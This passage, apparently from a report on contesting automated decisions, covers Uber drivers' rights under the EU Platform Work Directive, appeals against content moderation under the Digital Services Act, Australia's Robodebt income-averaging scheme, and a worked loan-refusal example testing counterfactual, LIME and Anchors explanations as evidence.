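Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In August, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. The Czech draft would mostly apply from 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). *A window of opportunity at risk* criticises the German debate for narrowing to who counts as an employee, at the expense of the rules on algorithms.

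In a country that has missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but otherwise the driver can rely only on the GDPR. Most of the drivers who won in Amsterdam worked in Britain, where the directive does not apply.

### What the contact person can do

The credit laws let an applicant ask for reasons or a review, but they do not require the lender to provide someone to discuss the reasons with. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide such a person, so it contains the clearest legal duty of dialogue among the laws discussed so far. The driver also gets written reasons before the conversation and a written reply after a review. He can use the reasons to decide what to ask about, and he can show the reply to a court.

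How useful the conversation is depends on what the contact person knows. To discuss a suspicion of fraud, she needs to know at least which trips triggered it, which rule the software applied to them, and what the employee who made the decision took into account. If her screen shows only the words "fraudulent activities", she can only repeat Uber's original message. Platforms will object that drivers could use such details to evade the fraud checks. That is a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but hardly a reason to hide from a driver which of his trips looked suspicious.

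The contact person's power to change the decision is less certain. Article 11 requires the platform to give contact persons the competence, training and authority to do their job, but describes that job as discussing and clarifying the decision. The staff who oversee the software under Article 10, by contrast, must have the authority to override it. A platform could therefore employ contact persons who can explain a suspension but not lift it. Article 11 also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision.

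The duty to provide a contact person could lead to scripted calls. A platform with thousands of drivers will want its contact persons to give consistent answers, and the cheapest way to ensure that is a list of approved sentences. The driver would speak to a polite person and the platform would have a record of the call, but the driver would learn nothing. Such a call would be the "procedural sedative" that Metikoš warns about. The lack of an explanation would be less obvious to the driver than it would be in an uninformative letter.

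National laws could reduce the risk by allowing the contact person to suspend a decision while someone checks the driver's account, or by requiring her to pass new facts to a person who can suspend it. The Dutch authority's draft guidance on human intervention under the GDPR, as described by PPC Land, similarly says that assessors must actually use their authority to overrule the software when a case warrants it. Regulators could also ask platforms how often a conversation changed the outcome, a figure missing from the Amsterdam case. A low number might only mean that the original decisions were good, but a platform that had never reversed a decision after thousands of calls would need to explain why.

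Data protection authorities enforce these articles and have some leverage because they can fine companies up to 4% of turnover, the same limit that applied to Uber.

### What worker representatives add

A driver who talks to a contact person knows only his own case. If she tells him that his cancellation rate was unusually high, he can't compare it with other drivers' rates. Workers' representatives can compare many cases, and the directive helps them do so. They receive more detailed information about the software than individual workers do, and they take part in an evaluation of its effects at least every two years. They can also bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the reasonable cost. Representatives of self-employed workers have fewer of these rights, but they can still request reviews on a driver's behalf.

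The Uber cases suggest that support from organisations matters, because few drivers could have paid for five years of proceedings over one account. A union and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, organised the Amsterdam litigation, and the French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a book chapter on the Dutch cases, treats them as part of a wider campaign in which workers use data rights against platforms.

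Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a new collective action against Uber. The claim covers drivers in seven countries and challenges the company's use of an automated system to set pay and allocate rides. The foundation pooled records of completed rides, obtained through access requests, and gave them to economists at the consultancy Oxera. In a preliminary report, they conclude that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour because of the system, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337.

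These figures come from a claimant, and drivers who send in their data may be the ones who already feel underpaid. Uber will no doubt dispute the comparison. But even a well-trained contact person could not have given a driver this information, because a system can follow its rules correctly on every ride and still leave half the drivers worse off.

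## Appeals against content moderation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles people to written reasons and an appeal when an online platform removes or hides their post or closes their account. The largest platforms have had to comply since 2023 and most others since February 2024. Users of large platforms file tens of millions of complaints under the DSA every six months, whereas the Platform Work Directive, which gives drivers similar rights, is too new to have produced results. These platforms must also publish how many decisions they take and how many they reverse, so the DSA provides far more data on contestation than any of the credit or employment laws.

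### Reasons, complaint and outside review

Article 17 requires a platform to send the affected person a statement of reasons, whether software or an employee made the decision. She does not have to ask for it. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list its minimum contents:

- the restriction, and where and for how long it applies;
- the facts behind it, including whether someone reported the content;
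- whether the platform used automated means to find the content or to decide about it;
- the law or platform rule that the content broke, and why;
- how she can challenge the decision.

The statement of reasons must be specific enough for the user to use the available remedies. A photographer whose picture is removed should therefore learn that software removed it and why it broke the rule on nudity. The platform does not have to explain how the software recognised nudity, so on this point Article 17 requires less than the GDPR.

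Under Article 20 she then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to "enable and facilitate" precise and well-supported complaints. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. This prevents the cycle Sarra feared under the GDPR, in which software reviews other software's decisions. People who reported someone else's post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

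Article 21 lets either kind of complainant go to a certified dispute body independent of the platform. The platform pays most of the cost, and users pay nothing or a small fee. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight member states. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions, and users can still go to court.

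### Billions of statements, millions of complaints

Platforms send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November the number listed had risen to 4.7 billion. Most statements have little to do with speech. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in some months.

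The 43% figure depends on how platforms label their own decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' separate summary reports. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their summary reports describe extensive automation. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual but dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The label matters to someone deciding whether to complain because it should show whether a person has already looked at her post.

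Some statements are missing from the database. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other measures that it took on its own initiative under its own rules, excluding advertisements, but the database held only 170,000 matching statements.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the first two years and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, finds a higher rate among very large platforms, which reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39.1%). These figures exclude another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose the outcomes. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it resolved,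 YouTube in 9.6% and the fashion marketplace SHEIN in 93.5%.

### From removals to reversals on Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 23,800,120 pieces of ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and marketplace listings. Facebook received 2,253,559 complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 pieces after a complaint.

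- Complaints per removal: 2,253,559 / 23,800,120 = 9.5%
- Reversals per complaint: 786,034 / 2,253,559 = 34.9%
- Reversals per removal: 786,034 / 23,800,120 = 3.3%

Out of 1,000 removals, about 95 led to a complaint and 33 to a reversal. The figures are approximate because some complaints and reversals concern removals from an earlier period.

Neither 34.9% nor 3.3% is Facebook's error rate. People choose whether to complain, and those who believe that the platform made a mistake have more reason to do so. Contested removals may therefore contain more errors than the rest. On the other hand, many people with a good case never complain, because the post was trivial or they missed the notice. If *u* is the unknown share of mistakes among uncontested removals, and every reversal corrected a real mistake, then:

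error rate = 0.095 × 34.9% + 0.905 × *u*

If Facebook made no mistakes among the uncontested removals, the overall error rate is 3.3%. If 5% of those removals were wrong, it is 7.8%, and if they were wrong as often as the contested ones, it is 34.9%. Estimating *u*, the share of uncontested removals that were wrong, would require re-examining a random sample of them. Meta audits random samples of its decisions, but the accuracy indicator it publishes is the share of automated actions it later reversed, which is 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta acknowledges that not every restored item was removed in error and that some errors go uncorrected.

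The reasons for removal show how misleading a reversal rate can be.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55.1 | 7.6 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 93.6 | 2.5 |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27.2 | 1.0 |

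Complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as complaints about hateful conduct removals, but Facebook reversed the same share of removals in both categories. This is because hardly anyone contests a cybersecurity removal, although almost everyone who does succeeds. People accused of hateful conduct complain more readily, perhaps because they reject the rule or resent the accusation.

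For the same reason, SHEIN's 93.5% does not prove that it moderates worse than YouTube. Some sellers may have got a listing back by supplying a missing document, which is a form of recourse but little evidence that the removal was wrong. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints on very large platforms in that half-year. It may receive more such complaints than other platforms, or it may be quicker to judge a complaint manifestly unfounded.

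It is unclear how carefully the platforms review complaints. The median complaint to Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours. Giving each of the 45.3 million complaints one minute of human attention would take about 755,000 working hours. Large companies could staff that, but a minute leaves little time to consider a user's argument. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over its appeals process. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission objected that the process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply supporting evidence. Meta denies any breach.

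### Winning before a dispute body

Very few users take their complaints beyond the platform. They submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform.

Platforms probably lose many of these appeals on procedural grounds, not because their own reviews were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest out-of-court dispute settlement bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not sent the disputed content, and the centre found for the user by default. The centre examined the content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those, or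 59%. Including the defaults, platforms lost 88% of the cases decided.

Most of the cases the centre examined concerned posts that a platform had left up, many of them reported by organisations that campaign against hate speech. The centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove content and 35% of fewer than 150 decisions to suspend accounts. These cases are also selected, so their overturn rates do not give the missing error rate either.

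A decision in the user's favour often changes nothing. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. The other users can at best win by default, so Meta receives no argument for why the suspension was wrong. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but about 13% of Meta cases. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases.

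Eder and colleagues, who report the Berlin figures, work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the growth of dispute settlement. But Appeals Centre Europe describes a similar problem. After issuing more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups, it knew of only a handful of these decisions that platforms had carried out. This is the last of the five failures Stewart describes, in which a person wins but nobody corrects the record.

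The procedure can work well, though slowly, when a platform cooperates. In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested the removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre examined the picture and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

### How much the statements explain

Early statements explained little. Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook cited the same section of its terms for every violation of them, and described the facts with one of two sentences, such as "This account was determined to violate terms of use". Kaushal and colleagues concluded that such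 text does not necessarily help people identify what was wrong or build a case. The marketplace AliExpress was an exception, telling some sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and suggests that the problem persists. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading that was true of 24. The best statement identified two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use, so its developer would know what to fix or dispute. Another platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the results, but the sample is too small to represent the billions of statements that exist.

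None of the 25 statements named a way to challenge the decision. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission's form has no field for that information. Both studies examined entries in the public database, and the notices that users receive may contain more. However, Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms still fail to tell users clearly about dispute bodies.

### Experiments on the design of appeals

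Before the DSA applied, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether a better appeal procedure would change how people see automated moderation. Their large online experiment, reported in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. No design made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants often objected to more than the decision, including automation, inconsistent enforcement and content moderation itself, which an employee who rechecks one post cannot resolve.

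Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between review procedures for algorithmic decisions. The procedures differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a quick human review in which they could take part, and rated human review with participation as the fairest.

The results are compatible, since people may want a human to hear them and still doubt that a particular company will listen. Both studies measured what people thought of a procedure rather than whether it corrected mistakes. The newer studies of the DSA count millions of real outcomes but have no comparison group, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one feature of the procedure.

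### Did better reasons improve the appeals?

The available evidence suggests that reversals depended mainly on the right to appeal rather than on the reasons platforms gave. Platforms reversed tens of millions of decisions even though the reasons they published were mostly boilerplate. This is plausible because a user usually knows what she posted, and the reviewer can look at the same post. A photographer can object that her picture follows the rules without understanding the software. A loan applicant who was refused because of another woman's debt cannot object in the same way, since she cannot see the bank's file.

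Reasons should matter more when a platform closes an account than when it removes a post, because the user may not know which of several hundred posts led to the closure. Facebook restored 22.7% of the accounts whose owners complained, compared with 34.9% of the removed posts that users complained about. Vague reasons may contribute to the gap, but so may the many fake accounts, whose owners can also complain.

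It is unknown whether better reasons would lead to more appeals or better ones. The DSA introduced its duties on reasons and appeals together, so their effects are hard to separate, and differences in appeals between platforms reflect their products and users as much as their notices. A platform could test this by sending a random half of its users a specific reason, such as which part of a photograph broke the rule, and the other half only the name of the rule. It would have to compare the quality of the complaints as well as their number, because clear reasons might persuade people with hopeless cases not to complain, and fewer complaints with a higher success rate could be a good result.

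## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the burden of contesting

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government asked welfare recipients to correct its figures for their earnings up to five years earlier, and it could demand money from those who didn't reply. This required recipients to know far more about their own cases than a user needs to know to contest a removed post. They could use an online portal, call a helpline and request as many reassessments as they liked, but the government still charged hundreds of thousands of them with debts that had no legal basis.

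### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the welfare service run by the Department of Human Services, pays benefits fortnightly, and the law bases each payment on the person's income in that fortnight. The tax office normally knows only the total for the year. Glenn (2017) reported on the scheme in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the federal government. He says the department had compared the two sets of records since 2004. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a year's income evenly over the fortnights only after trying every other way to find out the real earnings.

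Robodebt made this last resort routine. If someone did not reply to the department's letter, or confirmed the tax office's total, software divided the income evenly over the employment period their employer had reported. The department expected to handle about 783,000 cases this way in 2016–17.

In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half. The rules let her earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and deduct 50 cents for each dollar above that. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software calculates:

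- annual income: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000;
- averaged income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight;
- benefit she should have lost: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight;
- debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850.

With the 10% "recovery fee" that the department often added, she is told to pay $6,435, although she owes nothing. Her case comes up because the tax office recorded $26,000 in earnings and Centrelink recorded none. Both records are right, since she had no reason to report her wages to Centrelink before she claimed a benefit.

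The example assumes that her employer told the tax office she had worked there all year. If the employer had given the correct end date, the software would have assigned the income to the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give precise dates. One complainant to the Ombudsman, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had left a job in November 2010 and then claimed a benefit. The software spread her pay over the whole tax year, and the department demanded $5,874.53. It later reduced the debt to zero.

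Averaging could also produce a debt that was too low. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. The department had this figure before the scheme began, though it does not show how large the differences were. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to get a wrong result, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

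### What people could do in the portal

The department's first letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. It did not explain averaging. Many people saw a correct annual total and confirmed it, without knowing that they were agreeing to have it spread over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. Glenn investigated several complaints in which the department later reduced the debt:

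| Person | First debt | After reassessment | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was abroad |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | She did not know how to correct the fortnightly figures |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She had her payslips but did not know how to enter them |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | The letters went to an online account she had set up for health insurance |
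| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He confirmed the annual total because it was correct |

Glenn chose these complaints as illustrations, so they show different ways people could fail in the same procedure, but not how large the typical error was. Ms D, who considered herself reasonably well educated, suspected averaging and asked for a reassessment online. She says she learned by text message at 2 am the next day that the department had upheld the debt. An expert reduced it after she took her payslips to an office and asked for another review, but she still did not understand why.

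The interactive portal hardly offered a dialogue, because the department asked the questions and people with questions of their own had to find someone to answer them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission found that officials had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to force people online.

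People who did reach someone often learned little. Mr J made three calls, lasting more than an hour and a half in total, about a debt of $92.28. On the first call, a staff member told him that there seemed to be an error and that he did not need to do anything. Two days later he received a demand for payment. The department removed the debt after he provided his earnings, and later admitted that various officers had been unable to explain how the debt was calculated.

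People who understood what the department wanted still had to find the evidence. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. It could have required employers and banks to provide records, but it had stopped using that power for these cases. When Ms H asked it to contact her former employer, an officer told her that this was her responsibility. Centrelink had already contacted the employer in December 2010, and its file recorded the date she had stopped work.

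Most people never supplied figures of their own. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of those who received a letter made contact, and half of these accepted the tax office's figures, leaving about 20% who might supply their own. The full scheme had similar results. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. The low appeal rate in the pilots, about 2%, was not evidence that the debts were right. Reviewers changed or cancelled the debt in seven of the eight appeals they had finished, though mostly because of slight miscalculations.

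Glenn recommended that the letters explain averaging, warn that it was less accurate for people with irregular incomes, and show the helpline number on the first page. A sentence such as "we have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight" would have helped the woman in the example more than the portal did, because she would have seen the mistake at once.

But a clear letter would have left the demand in place. Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and did not ask whether the department could lawfully infer fortnightly earnings from an annual total. The Royal Commission criticised him for this because he had seen 2014 legal advice that cast doubt on the method. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the recommendations. Seven months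 later the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

### Individual victories and the end of the scheme

For some time, several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, had been setting debts aside because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same argument had no easy way of learning that it had succeeded.

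In early 2019 government lawyers advised the department that it had no legal basis for averaging the income of a woman called Masterton, who was challenging her debt in the Federal Court. Instead of defending the method and getting a ruling, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Deanna Amato brought a second case, which ended in November 2019 when the government conceded and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

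The government announced in 2020 that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. People did not each have to prove what they had earned, because the department's records showed whose income it had averaged.

Compensation took longer. A class action that began in November 2019 led to a $112 million settlement a year later. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved this in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The amount averages $3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*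 reports that the money is due before the end of 2026. In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the firm that financed the class action had appealed over its share.

Parliament has since changed some of the law. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a bill on the settlement passed in September. The bill protects the payments from tax and income tests, so that compensation for a false welfare debt does not reduce anyone's current benefit. In October 2024, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended. The commission's 57 recommendations also called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a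 clear path to review, and to restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts.

### Who should do the work

The technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation places the work of finding and challenging bad decisions on individuals, most of whom lack the time, money and expertise for it. A right that few people can use may do harm if it persuades legislators that they have dealt with the problem. The Australian law journal LSJ quotes a similar warning about making disadvantaged people disprove a claim by the government.

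Robodebt supports the objection and also shows that the work of contesting a debt falls unevenly. A person with a steady job, well-kept payslips and a stable address could correct the figures in an evening, but was less likely to have an irregular income. Casual workers, people who had moved often and people in poor health had more to correct and fewer resources for doing it. Ms C told the minister that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, and had then lost her job.

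However, most of this burden came from the rule that silence created a debt, rather than from the right to object. Removing the portal and the appeals would have left everyone with the averaged figure. It would be better to leave the burden of proof with the organisation that makes the decision. The department's own guidelines stated that "evidence is required to support the claim that a legally recoverable debt exists". Under that rule, a woman who never opens the letter owes nothing until an officer has obtained her payroll records.

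The department replied that it averaged incomes only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide better information. That argument would be reasonable if nobody else had the information, but employers often had it too, and the department could compel them to hand it over. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* lists this change in fact-finding first among the things that set the scheme apart.

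Keeping the burden of proof on the department costs money, and the department could not have investigated 783,000 cases a year by the old method. But it might not have lost much by investigating fewer. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so investigations it had been doing each year had probably already recovered most of the money. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation is also less useful to someone applying for a loan, because a bank does not have to prove that she is a bad risk before refusing her. It works best where an organisation takes away something a person already has, such as money or an account.

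The same is true of suspending a decision while someone challenges it. Ms H had asked for a reassessment a month before a debt collector told her to pay immediately. Ms C agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week, although she turned out to owe $507.55. The department promised in 2017 to pause recovery during internal reviews, and the Royal Commission recommended a general policy of this kind. A pause removes the pressure to pay first and argue later, and the government loses little because it can collect the money afterwards if it is right. There is nothing to pause when a lender refuses a loan. Suspending an Uber driver's deactivation would let him drive during the review, which is harder to justify if the suspicion is serious.

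Representatives can take over much of the remaining work. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, acted for both Masterton and Amato, neither of whom could easily have taken the government to court alone. The Royal Commission recommended that the government take such work into account when funding legal services, and consider a national telephone line for welfare advocates. In the EU, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them. It also allows member states to let such organisations act without a person's authorisation, which matters more to people who do not know anything is wrong.

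The tribunal cases show that even a good representative may win only for one client. The department corrected the winners' records, which let it avoid correcting anyone else's. A duty to review similar cases would prevent this. If a tribunal finds a fault in a method, the organisation should have to either appeal or find and reconsider every other case in which it used that method. This is easier with software than with human decisions, because software applies the same rule every time and can record each use. The 2020 refunds reached people who had never complained, but those people had to register for a share of the later compensation.

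Under such a duty, someone would have to decide which cases are similar, and organisations would have an interest in defining the group narrowly. The duty would also help only with faults that many cases share. A loan applicant whose file contains another woman's debt may be the only person with that problem, and she would still have to find evidence that the debt is not hers.

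## A refused loan worked through: which evidence can overturn a decision

An applicant might challenge a refusal by proving that a debt belongs to someone else, or by showing that the bank's software treats similar people inconsistently or that equally good software would have approved her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) ranks such evidence by how much it proves, and concludes that the best-known technical explanations prove too little to reverse a decision.

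Suppose a woman called Ruth applies to a bank for a loan. All the figures about her are invented. Her file contains:

- requested loan: €5,000 over 36 months;
- net income: €2,400 a month;
- existing debts: €9,000;
- savings: €4,800.

The bank's model uses these data to estimate a 57% chance that she will repay. The bank approves applicants whose chance is above 60%, so it refuses her.

### What it means for the refusal to be wrong

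Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve Ruth if she will in fact repay. Nobody can know this in advance.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* stands for her true data, *p*(*x*) for the real share of people with such data who repay, and *τ* for the bank's threshold of 0.6.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that share, and on the data in the file, which may contain mistakes.

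"Normatively" refers only to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay. A refusal can be epistemically correct and still normatively wrong. If 55 in 100 people with Ruth's data would repay, the bank's policy is to refuse all 100, including those 55. The paper ties contestation to the bank's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can hardly object when a customer asks it to follow its own policy.

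Two weaker kinds of error concern people who resemble Ruth. The paper ranks all four from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | Ruth would repay, but the bank refused her | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justify approval at the bank's own threshold | Wrong data in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
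| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about someone very similar | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone very similar | A LIME attribution that conflicts with common sense |

Most models make errors somewhere, so showing one of the last two gives the bank little reason to change its decision about Ruth.

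### Three explanations that prove too little

#### A counterfactual

The bank's software searches for a small change that would have reversed the decision. It finds that if Ruth had asked for €5,200, the model would have estimated her chance of repaying at 61%, and she would have got the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in a public set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 and approved the same person for 1,382. They had let the model grow without limits, so it fitted accidents in its training data. It was right about only 68% of people, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%, the share who were good risks. No bank should use such a model, but better models can have the same fault in a milder form.

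Ruth might argue that two nearly identical people should get the same decision, which the paper calls a continuity rule. If the rule holds for her and an imaginary twin who asks for €5,200, the bank is wrong about one of them. But if only half of the people like them repay, the bank was right to refuse Ruth and should have refused the twin too. The paper's first theorem shows only that some decision near Ruth's is wrong.

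The continuity rule also has exceptions. A lender that refuses a 17-year-old and approves an otherwise identical 18-year-old can be right both times, because the law treats them differently. Any fixed threshold creates more exceptions. With a cutoff of 60%, even a perfect model would refuse someone with a 59.9% chance of repaying and approve someone with a 60.1% chance. A close counterfactual is therefore weak evidence even that one of the two decisions is wrong.

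Ruth's counterfactual is a little stronger because the twin borrows more than she does. If borrowing more never makes repayment more likely, the twin cannot be a safer borrower than Ruth, so refusing Ruth and approving the twin cannot both be right, though Ruth still doesn't know which decision is wrong.

#### A LIME attribution

LIME, a feature attribution method, creates many slightly altered copies of Ruth's file and records the model's estimate for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results. The weight of each input in the formula indicates whether that input raises or lowers the estimate in cases similar to hers. Every extra €100 Ruth requests adds 2 percentage points to the estimate.

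This conflicts with what the paper calls a monotonicity rule, here that asking for more should never help. But the formula is an approximation, and the odd weight might come from a poor fit. The second theorem provides a test, as long as LIME alters each input independently:

- If the altered requests have a standard deviation of €200, the amount moves the formula's result by a standard deviation of 0.04, which is a variance of 0.04² = 0.0016.
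- If the model's estimates never rose with the amount, the formula's mean squared error would be at least 0.0016.
- LIME's actual error is 0.0009, so the estimates must really rise with the amount somewhere near Ruth. If the monotonicity rule is right, some of them are wrong.

However, a wrong estimate does not always cause a wrong decision. The paper gives a counterexample with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, an approval threshold of 0.5, and a true chance of repaying equal to *x*. For values of *x* of 0.5 and above, the model estimates 2 − 2*x*, which falls as *x* rises, when it should rise too. For an applicant with *x* = 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6. The bank approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her, and all of these approvals are correct.

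Monotonicity rules have exceptions too. Higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment.

#### An Anchors rule

Anchors searches for a short rule such that the model almost always makes the same decision when the rule holds. The model refuses 95% of the altered copies of Ruth's file that have debts above €8,000 and a request below €5,100. Ruth's own rule is that anyone whose savings cover the whole loan should get it. Suppose that 20% of all copies satisfy both rules. At most 5% of all copies can satisfy the Anchors rule and still get approval, so at least 15% of all copies are refused even though they deserve approval under Ruth's rule.

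If Ruth's rule is right, the bank would be wrong about people like these. But the rule does not cover Ruth herself, because she has €4,800 and wants €5,000. If it did cover her and had no exceptions, her own refusal would be wrong and she would not need Anchors. The paper's claim that such conflicts reveal only errors in nearby cases is therefore too strong, and its own counterexample uses an applicant the rule does not cover. This matters little in practice because rules without exceptions are rare. For example, someone with enough savings for the loan may have debts far larger than those savings.

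### Wrong data and what-if access

Now suppose that €3,000 of Ruth's €9,000 in recorded debts belongs to another woman with the same name. Ruth can find the error by reading her file, but she must also show that it matters. With what-if access, she enters debts of €6,000, leaves everything else unchanged, and gets an estimate of 68%.

According to the fifth theorem, the refusal is epistemically wrong if Ruth can prove her true data and the model decides correctly on them. If the bank accepts her proof but disputes that the model is right, it admits that it does not trust its own model, which also undermines the refusal.

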